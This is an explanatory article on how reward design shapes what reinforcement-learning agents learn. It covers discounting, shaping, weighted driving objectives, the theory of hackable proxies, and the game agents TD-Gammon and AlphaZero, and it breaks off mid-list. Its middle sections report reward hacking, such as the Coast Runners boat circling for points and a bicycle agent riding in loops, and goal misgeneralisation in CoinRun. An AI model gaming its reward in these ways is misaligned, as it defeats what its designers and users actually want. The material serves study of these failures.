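# How the choice of reward shapes what reinforcement-learning agents learn: final results in games, weighted objectives in driving

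## What a reward function is and how it becomes behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Researchers have used it to train programs that play games, control robots and drive cars. A program acts, receives a number after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and somebody has to write it. It can be very short for a board game. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned only from the result of each game. Reward functions for driving tend to be longer, because a good journey has to be safe, quick, comfortable and legal.

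### The basic terms

The program that learns is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state*, such as the arrangement of pieces on a board or the positions and speeds of the cars around a junction. The agent chooses an *action*, such as moving a piece or braking, and the environment moves to a new state. The reward function then gives the agent a number for that step, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its learned rule for choosing an action in each state. In most current systems the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each available action.

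One run of the task, from the first state to the last, is an *episode*: one game, or one drive. Training does not aim at the reward of any single step. It aims at the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards shrunk:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, n is the number of steps, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, every reward counts in full, however late it comes. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, describes chess and Go with γ = 1 and a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end.

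The choice of the discount factor γ can matter as much as the rewards themselves. Suppose a maze gives a reward of +1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 1, an agent that wanders for a thousand steps before leaving earns the same return as one that walks straight out, so the agent has no incentive to hurry. With γ = 0.9, leaving on the third step earns 0.81 and leaving on the fifth earns about 0.66. If a driving agent acts ten times a second and γ is 0.99, a reward one minute away is discounted to about 0.25% of its value, so the reward for reaching the destination hardly counts at the start of the drive.

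Chance affects most episodes, so designers compare policies by their expected return, the average over many runs. This measure ranks every possible policy from worst to best. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, point out that a different measure typically changes the ranking, and therefore what the agent learns. Designers who write a reward function are in effect choosing that ranking, usually without being able to see much of it.

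### From reward to behaviour

There are far too many policies to try them all, so most algorithms rely on a *value function*, an estimate of the return the agent can expect from a given state if it keeps following its current policy. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) explains that values turn a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the present. The agent can therefore judge whether a move helped before the game ends.

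In a common design, which Plaat's book covers under the name *actor-critic*, the policy is the actor and the value function is the critic. Training repeats a short loop:

1. The agent acts. It follows its current policy, with some randomness, so that it also tries actions that have not looked best so far.
2. The value function learns. The algorithm compares the value of the old state with the reward just received plus the (discounted) value of the new state, and moves the old value part of the way towards the new figure.
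3. The policy shifts. If the action turned out better than the value function had predicted, the algorithm makes that action more probable in that state. If it turned out worse, the algorithm makes it less probable.

The second step has a compact formula, known as temporal-difference learning:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the value of the old state, V(s′) is the value of the new one, r is the reward, and α is the learning rate, which scales each correction. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error. The reward affects the policy only through these errors. The agent can learn this way without storing a description of the reward function or representing "reward" as something to pursue. This matters when the trained agent meets situations that were not in its training.

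### How a result at the end reaches the first move

If the only reward comes at the end, the algorithm has to work out which of the earlier moves led to it. This is the *credit assignment* problem, which the computer scientist Marvin Minsky raised in 1961. A three-move game can show how temporal-difference learning handles it.

Suppose the agent moves from position A to B, then to C, and then to a win. The rewards for these moves are 0, 0 and +1. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5. All values start at 0, and the agent plays the same moves every time. The values then change as follows.

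| After game | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |

In the first game the moves from A and B lead to positions whose value is still 0, so there is no error to correct. Only the last move brings a surprise, a reward of 1 where the prediction was 0, and half of that surprise goes into the value of C. In the second game the move from B arrives at a position now worth 0.5, and B rises to 0.25. The value of A does not change until the third game. With further play all three values approach 1. (Had γ been 0.9, they would settle at 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C.)

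The algorithm can now use these values to improve the policy's choice of opening move, even though that move earns no reward itself. Suppose that A also allows a move to D, a position from which the agent always loses, and that the values have settled at +1 for B and −1 for D. If the agent chooses between the two moves at random, its predicted return at A is 0. Moving to B beats that prediction by 1 and moving to D falls short of it by 1, so the algorithm raises the probability of moving to B. Once the agent moves to B nine times in ten, the prediction at A is 0.8, and moving to B beats it by only 0.2.

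Pignatelli and colleagues stress that feedback in real tasks is often late and noisy and carries little information about its cause, which makes it hard to tell lucky outcomes from earned ones. In one tiny environment they describe, the first action alone decides whether the agent reaches the reward. An algorithm that strengthened every action in a successful episode would strengthen the later actions as much as the first. It would need many episodes to learn that the later actions made no difference. The more steps there are between an action and the final reward, the more episodes the algorithm needs.

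Knox and colleagues note that much of what makes a car journey good or bad is known only at the end, perhaps after minutes or hours, and that designers are therefore tempted to add rewards along the way.

### Kinds of reward

Some terms for reward functions describe when the rewards arrive, and others describe why the designer included them, so several of the labels below can apply to a single function. The examples are invented, except where they follow common practice.

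| Kind | Meaning | In a board game | On a car journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Arrives only when the task ends | +1 for winning at chess, −1 for losing | +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a crash that ends the drive |
| Sparse | Zero at almost every step | A point in ludo each time a piece gets home | A point at each of three drop-off stops |
| Dense | Not zero at most steps | The points for each turn at Scrabble | −1 for every second until arrival |
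| Shaping | Added to make learning easier | A small bonus in chess for each captured piece | A small bonus for staying near the centre of the lane |
| Multi-objective | Built from several wanted outcomes | Winning, less a charge for thinking time | Progress, less charges for collisions and for harsh braking |

A terminal reward is the extreme case of a sparse reward. Shaping rewards are often dense because they are meant to give the agent something to learn from before it first succeeds at the task.

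A multi-objective reward must still be reduced to one number, usually by a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. For a car, the reward might be 1 for each metre of progress, minus 5 for each harsh application of the brake, and minus 1,000 for a collision. The weights determine how much of one objective makes up for a loss in another. In this example, braking harshly once to gain five metres leaves the return unchanged. Knox and colleagues list many more attributes that a full account of driving would have to weight, including obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, and effects on pedestrians and cyclists.

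Whether a term is shaping or an objective depends on what the designer wants, which may not be clear from the formula alone. A penalty for jerky steering is an objective if passenger comfort matters for its own sake, but shaping if the designer added it only because smooth policies are easier to learn. Knox and colleagues advise designers to measure outcomes, not the means of reaching them, but concede that the boundary is unclear in tasks like driving, where nobody has agreed on the true reward.

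### The true objective, the written reward and the learned goal

People use the word "goal" for three different things when they discuss trained agents. The *true objective* is what the designers or the people affected want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *written reward* is the function the agent trains on, and it is a *proxy reward* where it differs from the true objective. The *learned goal* is what the trained policy pursues, judged by its behaviour.

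Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate a very similar division with a robot that moves a mug. The designer wants the mug moved to a new place within a certain time, without anything being broken. They may write a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or misplacing the mug. Once deployed, the robot may behave in a way that matches neither what the designer wanted nor the formula.

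*Reward hacking*, also known as specification gaming, occurs when an agent collects high reward in a way that defeats the true objective. It results from a gap between that objective and the written reward. DeepMind (2020) describes an agent that steered a boat in the racing game Coast Runners. The designers wanted it to finish the race quickly and gave it a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the course. Under that reward, the best policy was to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

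Researchers define reward hacking differently. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable only if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than an existing baseline policy, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this second definition less strict. Suppose human drivers earn a true return of 60, a trained policy earns 70, and further training on the proxy lowers the policy's true return to 65. The proxy is then hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but the policy is not reward hacking by the baseline definition, because 65 is still above the human drivers' 60.

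*Goal misgeneralisation* concerns the other gap, between the written reward and the learned goal, and can occur even when the reward is correct. The standard demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used a platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

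The written reward helps tell the two failures apart. An agent that hacks its reward scores high on the function it trained on, whereas Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores low on it, because it is pursuing something else. An incompetent agent also scores low, so the definition of goal misgeneralisation requires the agent to keep its skills when conditions change. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show the difference between incompetence and misgeneralisation in an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. The agent got stuck when they turned its view upside down. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed competently and kept collecting negative rewards, although it could observe them.

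In these studies, "goal" describes an agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues say that their definition does not require any inner representation of a goal. The CoinRun agent is a good reason for this caution, because its value function and its policy had learned different things. The value function gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The policy simply moved right. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, moving away from the positions its value function rated highest.

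Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the altered game. The reward function was the same, but the new levels included cases in which following the coin and running to the right earned different returns. Shah and colleagues found something similar in a small grid world where apples earned reward. An agent trained only on short episodes, with monsters nearly always present, kept prioritising shields over apples after the monsters had gone, but agents trained on longer episodes did not.

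CoinRun's reward came only at the end of a run and correctly identified successes. But in the original training levels, it could not distinguish an agent that sought the coin from one that sought the far end. Less dramatic gaps of this kind are common. A reward only for winning is the same for a narrow win as for a crushing one, and a reward only for safe arrival is the same whether the car brakes gently or violently. In games, driving and language models, the reward determines some features of behaviour, while the rest depend on the range of training situations, the learning algorithm and chance.

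## What theory says about sparse, shaped and combined rewards

### The price of time in a terminal reward

A terminal reward can contain a trade-off between safety and time even when it has no explicit term for time. Suppose a driving agent earns 1 for reaching its destination and 0 for a crash, which ends the run. If the discount factor γ is below 1, an early arrival gives a higher return than a late one, so the agent can gain by taking risks that save time.

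To see how large those risks can be, compare two ways of driving. The careful one always arrives at step n. The hurried one arrives ten steps earlier but crashes with probability p. Their expected returns are:

careful: γⁿ⁻¹

hurried: (1 − p) × γⁿ⁻¹¹

The two are equal when 1 − p = γ¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, p is about 9.6%. This is the reward function's *indifference point*, the level of risk at which taking the risk and declining it are equally good for the agent. Below 9.6%, the agent does better by hurrying, however long the journey is. If the agent acts ten times a second, it would take that risk to save one second of driving. To save 69 steps, just under seven seconds, it would accept an even chance of crashing.

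A penalty for crashing reduces the added risk the agent will accept to save time, but it does not remove the trade-off. If the penalty is 10 and the crash happens when the hurried car would have arrived, the indifference point for saving ten steps falls to about 0.87%. Setting γ to 1 removes the trade-off, so the agent accepts no added risk to save time, but, as in the undiscounted maze, it also has no incentive to arrive sooner.

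A designer who wants prompt arrivals therefore has to build a penalty for delay into the objective. One way is to keep γ at 1 and subtract 0.001 from the reward at every step. Saving ten steps is then worth a 1% risk of crashing, again if the crash comes at the end, and the formula makes this trade-off explicit. But on a journey of more than 1,000 steps, the penalties add up to more than the reward for arriving, so an agent that crashes immediately earns more than one that completes the trip.

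### Shaping without changing the goal

Terminal rewards are also slow to learn from, so designers add shaping rewards for intermediate steps. In a well-known early failure, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that brought it nearer to the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

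Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a row of positions leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, the last step into the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so an agent that goes back and forth gains 1 per round trip. Without discounting, its total eventually exceeds anything it could earn by finishing.

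The remedy is to take back on the return journey whatever the agent earned on the way out. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's row, the potential rises by 3 from each position to the next. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now earns −4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did before the designer added any extra reward.

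Shaping of this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. A short proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The same cancellation happens between every pair of neighbouring brackets, and the whole sum collapses to

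γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer gives every final state a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not control, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which matters because training rarely finds the best policy. If instead the destination had a potential of 5 and a crash had 0, arriving after n steps would earn an extra 5γⁿ, so shaping would increase the reward for arriving relative to crashing.

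Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward without this form can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A designer who knows that an action is already a mistake, for example, can safely lower its reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies. Some published driving rewards contain shaping terms that are not guaranteed to do so.

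Since potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best, its only use is to speed up learning. The ideal potential would be V(s), the true value of each state under the best policy. The shaped reward would then be r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the prediction error from temporal-difference learning. If the outcomes of moves are not random, every correct move earns exactly 0 and every mistake brings an immediate loss, so the agent can tell which move was wrong before the game ends. Designers do not have the true values, but a rough estimate may be enough. For a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 and attempted moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with this kind of shaping makes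 the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates include the potential.

Potential-based shaping also preserves the faults of the original reward. If a designer adds it to the terminal driving reward above, with γ still at 0.99, the best policy still takes a crash risk of up to 9.6% to save ten steps. The theorem doesn't determine which policy a limited training run will end with, so two rewards that rank policies identically can still produce different agents if training ends before either agent has found the best policy.

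### What weights can and cannot select

Most driving rewards put a price on time openly, through the weights in a weighted sum. A simple model shows what such a weight does. Suppose a car travels at a steady speed v. Each kilometre takes 1/v hours, so the cost of time per kilometre is w_t/v, where w_t is the weight on time. Suppose also that the expected harm from crashes is k·v² per kilometre, where k is a constant for the road, and that the weight on this harm is w_c. Then:

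cost per kilometre = w_t/v + w_c·k·v²

Driving slowly wastes time and driving fast risks harm. The cost is lowest where its slope is zero, that is, where −w_t/v² + 2w_c·k·v = 0. Solving for v gives the best speed:

v = (w_t / (2k·w_c))^(1/3)

Because of the cube root, the best speed responds weakly to the weights. If it is 100 km/h, doubling the crash weight lowers it to about 79 km/h. Halving it requires multiplying the crash weight by eight, which cuts the expected harm per kilometre to a quarter. No finite crash weight stops the car. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so one can't predict how cautious a policy will be from a crash penalty of 1,000 without also knowing the penalty for a minute's delay.

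In this model, the designer can obtain any speed by choosing suitable weights. That is not always possible. Imagine that an agent has only three policies to choose from, with scores for speed and for safety:

| Policy | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |
| Hurried | 10 | 0 |

If the weight on speed is w and the weight on safety is 1 − w, the cautious policy scores 10(1 − w), the hurried policy scores 10w, and the balanced policy always scores 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5, and the balanced policy is never the best. As w rises past 0.5, the best policy switches from the cautious one to the hurried one. If the balanced policy scored 6 on each objective instead, it would be the best for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

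The balanced policy is still a reasonable choice by another standard. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy dominates it, and the set of all such policies is the *Pareto front*. All three policies here are on the front, because switching from any one to any other makes at least one objective worse. *Deconstructing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Ajridi, Röpke and colleagues, 2023) recommends computing the whole front when nobody yet knows how the user values the objectives. It shows that the reward in DeepDrive Zero, a small driving simulator, is a sum of up to six objectives, including distance to the destination, jerk, collisions and lane violations.

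How much the weighted sum loses by missing the balanced policy depends on whether only averages matter. An agent could toss a coin before each journey and drive cautiously on heads and hurriedly on tails. Its average scores would be 5 and 5, better than the balanced policy on both objectives. That might satisfy a fleet operator who looks only at yearly totals, but it would not satisfy a passenger, because every journey would be either very slow or dangerously fast.

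Ajridi and colleagues call the two views the *scalarised expected return* and the *expected scalarised return*. Suppose the user's satisfaction is speed multiplied by safety. The scalarised expected return averages each score first and then computes satisfaction, which gives the coin-tossing agent 5 × 5 = 25 and the balanced policy 16. The expected scalarised return computes satisfaction for each journey and then averages the results. This gives the coin-tossing agent 0, because one of its two scores is always 0, while the balanced policy still gets 16. The two calculations always agree when satisfaction is a weighted sum, so the designer doesn't have to choose between them in that case.

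### Limits, priorities and tests

The most common alternative to setting an exchange rate between safety and speed is a constraint, such as maximising speed provided that safety is at least 3. Among the three policies above, the balanced one is the fastest that meets this limit. But the result can change if the limit applies to the average rather than to each journey. An agent that drives hurriedly on seven journeys out of ten and cautiously on the other three averages 7 for speed and 3 for safety. It meets the limit on average and is faster than the balanced policy, even though its hurried journeys score 0 for safety.

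Another option is a strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order. The designer ranks the objectives and compares policies on the most important one, using the next only to break ties. If safety ranks above speed, the cautious policy wins. But exact ties are rare. In the speed model, a slower car is always slightly safer, so a strict priority for safety keeps the car parked. In practice, such an order needs some tolerance, a level beyond which extra safety no longer counts. Researchers have tried versions of this in driving.

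In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (AAAI 2026), Yu, Wu and Ke replace the hand-written reward with tests. They argue that drivers want to arrive within a certain time while staying safe, comfortable and within the rules, rather than minimise travel time above all else. A *pass-fail test* checks whether a complete run meets one such requirement. An *indicative test* measures the run on some scale, such as average speed, to guide learning before the agent can pass.

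The method compares runs in pairs and ranks the run that passes more tests higher. If both pass the same number, the run that passes the harder tests ranks higher, and a test counts as harder if fewer earlier runs have passed it. If the runs are still tied, the method compares their indicative measurements, starting with the one on which the agent has made the least progress. It then trains a neural network to give higher scores to the runs that win these comparisons, divides each score into rewards for single steps, and trains the policy on those rewards. The agent therefore still learns from a single number, but the designer does not choose the weights that determine it.

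Yu and colleagues tried the method on simulated robots. In one task, a two-legged walker had to run at a speed of 8 with its torso upright and more than 1.2 units above the ground. The standard hand-written reward gives height three times the weight of uprightness, yet the agent trained on it kept its torso upright but too low. The test-driven agent ran as fast and met both requirements, although all its measurements fluctuated more. Results were weaker with a different learning algorithm, PPO. On some tasks, the test-driven agent then did much worse than the agent trained on the standard reward.

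The paper also proves that if the score never ranks a run above another that is closer to passing every test, training on the score cannot move the policy further from passing them all. But nobody can measure that closeness during training, so the pairwise comparison is a rule of thumb. Replacing weights with pass marks also means that two runs that pass every test count as equal, so an agent gets no extra reward for driving more safely than the tests require. Somebody still has to decide where to set the pass marks.

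### Is one number enough?

These alternatives bear on a long-running dispute about reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They held that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and treated methods with several rewards as solutions for special cases. In their reply, "Scalar reward is not enough" (2021), Vamplew and colleagues disputed that methods built on a single number (a *scalar*) are the more general ones.

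No weighted sum of speed and safety selects the balanced policy, but a different single-number reward does. This reward is speed multiplied by safety, given at the end of each journey. Calculating it requires a record of the whole journey, whereas much of the formal work concerns *Markov* reward functions, which depend only on the agent's most recent step.

In 2021, Abel and colleagues tested the limits of Markov rewards by dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones and looking for a reward that gives every acceptable policy a higher return than every unacceptable one. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates their result that every finite environment has some division for which no such Markov reward function exists.

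An example close to one of theirs shows why. A car must pass two obstacles, going left or right around each. The designer wants it to take the same side both times but does not mind which. For "left, left" to beat "left, right", going left at the second obstacle must earn more than going right, but for "right, right" to beat "right, left", it must earn less. A reward that depends only on the current step cannot do both. The problem disappears if the state records which side the car took first. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, report that Abel and others later gave a simple procedure for adding such information to the state.

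Ajridi and colleagues describe a related problem, in which an agent can choose badly if it ignores the scores it has already collected. Suppose satisfaction is the sum of the squares of two scores, and the agent has already collected 1 and 5. It can now add either 5 and 1, or 3 and 4. If it counts only what it will add, the first choice seems better, with 26 against 25. If it also counts what it already has, the first choice gives totals of 6 and 6 and the second gives 4 and 9, so the second is better, with 97 against 72. Ajridi and colleagues therefore include the accumulated scores in the agent's state.

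Bowling and colleagues identify exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They consider preferences between histories, which are complete records of what happened, and between gambles over histories. A Markov reward function with a suitable discount factor, which may vary from step to step, can express these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard conditions for rational choice under risk. The driving examples in the table are invented.

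| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options are comparable, if only as a tie | Refusing to compare an injury with a delay |
| Transitivity | No cycles | Preferring route A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which is better | A limit on average risk |
| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst of three outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one | Wanting to save time, but never at any added risk |
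| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | Wanting to pass the second obstacle on whichever side one passed the first |

The continuity axiom explains why the terminal reward at the start of this section had an indifference point. It implies that at some probability of crashing, a gamble between an early arrival and a crash is exactly as good as a certain late arrival. Every reward function that values time has such a point, whether or not its designer has calculated it. A strict priority for safety has no such point, so no Markov reward can express it exactly.

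The three policies from earlier show how a constraint breaks independence. Suppose the goal is the highest average speed with an average safety of at least 3. The balanced policy meets the limit and the hurried one does not, so the balanced policy is better. Now suppose the agent follows the cautious policy on half of its journeys. If it follows the balanced policy on the other half, its average speed is 2 and its average safety is 7. If it follows the hurried policy instead, both averages are 5. Both combinations meet the limit, but the one with the hurried policy is faster, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case and conclude that constrained objectives do not always fit their notion of a goal.

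But a transport authority that sets a limit on average injuries has a goal in the ordinary sense of the word, and the theorem shows that no single Markov reward captures it. Whether the axioms describe all reasonable goals remains in dispute, and mathematics cannot settle that. Bowling and colleagues note that little is lost in principle by dropping the fifth axiom, because the reward for each step can simply be the increase in the value of the whole history so far. But computing that reward may require remembering everything that has happened, which no real agent can do.

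Later work has widened the class of goals an agent can pursue. Abel and Ho describe a 2025 method by Ávila Pires and colleagues in which the agent tracks a running stock alongside the usual state, so it can pursue aims such as keeping a total within a given range. Abel and Ho also argue that the size of a reward means nothing by itself, because two reward functions express the same goal if they rank behaviours in the same order, even if their numbers differ.

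### When a proxy reward is safe to optimise

So far the designer has known the true objective and looked for a way to write it down. Usually the written reward is only a proxy, and it may be hackable. The formal definition by Skalse and colleagues compares pairs of policies. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under one reward function and J₂ its expected return under another. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

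J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise they are unhackable. The definition is silent about how likely training is to move from one policy to the other.

Their main example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between. This proxy treats some outcomes as equal when the owner prefers one, but it never reverses the owner's ranking. A small change in the true values can make a proxy hackable. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable,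 because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

Even the safe proxies fail once the robot can act at random. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when the set contains all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic does not help.

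The proof relies on expected return being a weighted sum of a policy's *visit counts*, which are how often it takes each action in each state. Small changes to a randomised policy can move these counts in any direction. Unless two reward functions rank all policies the same way, some small change raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other.

The result is more hopeful for a finite set of policies, where Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects what it calls a minor oversight in this theorem, which holds only if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. They do lie on one line if, for example, the only policies are "always turn left", "always turn right" and a coin toss at the start between the two. Any reward function must then rate all three equally or rank the coin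 toss between the other two. Two reward functions that do rank the policies therefore either agree completely or are exact opposites. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* considers only two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is best under a repaired reward. It proves under its assumptions that the repaired reward is not hackable between them.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the theory to agents that have the right reward but train in a slightly inaccurate simulator. The simulator is *exploitable* if one policy scores higher than another in it but lower in the real environment. Like reward hacking, this is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. Unlike with reward hacking, restricting the agent to a finite set brings no general guarantee of avoiding it. The paper derives a safe planning horizon, within which any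 such reversal stays below a chosen size.

It is debatable how much these impossibility results should worry a designer. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict", because it counts a proxy as hackable if some bizarre policy would score badly on it while doing enormous good, such as a dishwashing agent that solves climate change, even though training would never find that policy. *Correlated Proxies* objects that this standard excludes practically every proxy anyone would use. A hackable reward may also never lead to hacking in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who built imperfect rewards by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to hacking in five.

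Some theorems predict what goes wrong when a reward omits features people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) showed that optimising such a proxy can drive the true reward arbitrarily low, if each further increase in a feature brings less benefit and requires giving up more of the others. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim a broader result for AI agents. From five axioms, including limited resources and an evaluation that covers only some aspects of quality, they derive that an optimised agent will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out. They also argue that evaluation covers a shrinking share of quality as agents gain more tools, because the number of tool combinations grows faster than anyone can check them.

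Limited resources matter in these arguments because an agent neglects comfort when comfort takes effort it could spend on something the reward measures. If smooth driving also prevents crashes, a reward for avoiding crashes may produce comfortable journeys even if it has no term for comfort.

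## Games trained only on the final result

In a board game, the reward can match the true objective exactly. The players want to win, and a program can apply the rules to the final position to determine who won. Designers can therefore train an agent on the result alone, without describing good play. Researchers have done so since the early 1990s.

### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built the first well-known example, TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their pieces, called checkers, along a track. The first to take all of them off the board wins. A win before the opponent has taken off any checkers is a *gammon* and counts double.

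*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that chose the moves for both sides in games of backgammon, always taking the move with the best estimated outcome. The network learned from these games by temporal-difference learning, and its only reward was the final result.

This reward distinguished gammons from ordinary wins, so the program had a reason to take risks even in a won game. Suppose one move wins 1 point for certain. Another wins a gammon, worth 2 points, with probability p, and otherwise loses 1 point. The risky move has an expected score of 2p − (1 − p), which equals 1 when p is two thirds. Above that probability, an agent trained on points should take the risk, while an agent trained only on wins should still choose the certain win. Kit Woolsey, then one of the world's top players, told Tesauro that the program's judgement of bold against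 safe play was "nothing short of phenomenal".

The network began with random moves, and its early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, while people need 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, it learned to hit the opponent's exposed checkers and to avoid exposing its own. It took tens of thousands of games to learn subtler ideas. After 200,000 games, a version that was given only the number of checkers at each point on the board played as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games.

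To improve the program further, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed descriptions of the position to the network's input. The stronger versions therefore used human knowledge to represent the board, but the reward was still only the final result. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. These are small samples for a game with dice, but experts also changed their own play because of the program. For 30 years they had played certain opening rolls by *slotting*, which leaves a checker exposed in the hope of building a strong position. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, and within a few years slotting had almost vanished from tournaments.

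### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Tesauro expected chess and Go to be harder than backgammon. Dice force a backgammon program into varied positions. Without chance, a program playing itself might reach only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. He suggested adding external randomness.

DeepMind's programs later did this. Its Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016, as Plaat recounts. The successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself. AlphaZero then applied a more general version of the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe its training loop:

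1. A neural network with random initial parameters looks at the position. It outputs a probability for each move, written **p**, and a value v, its estimate of the final result.
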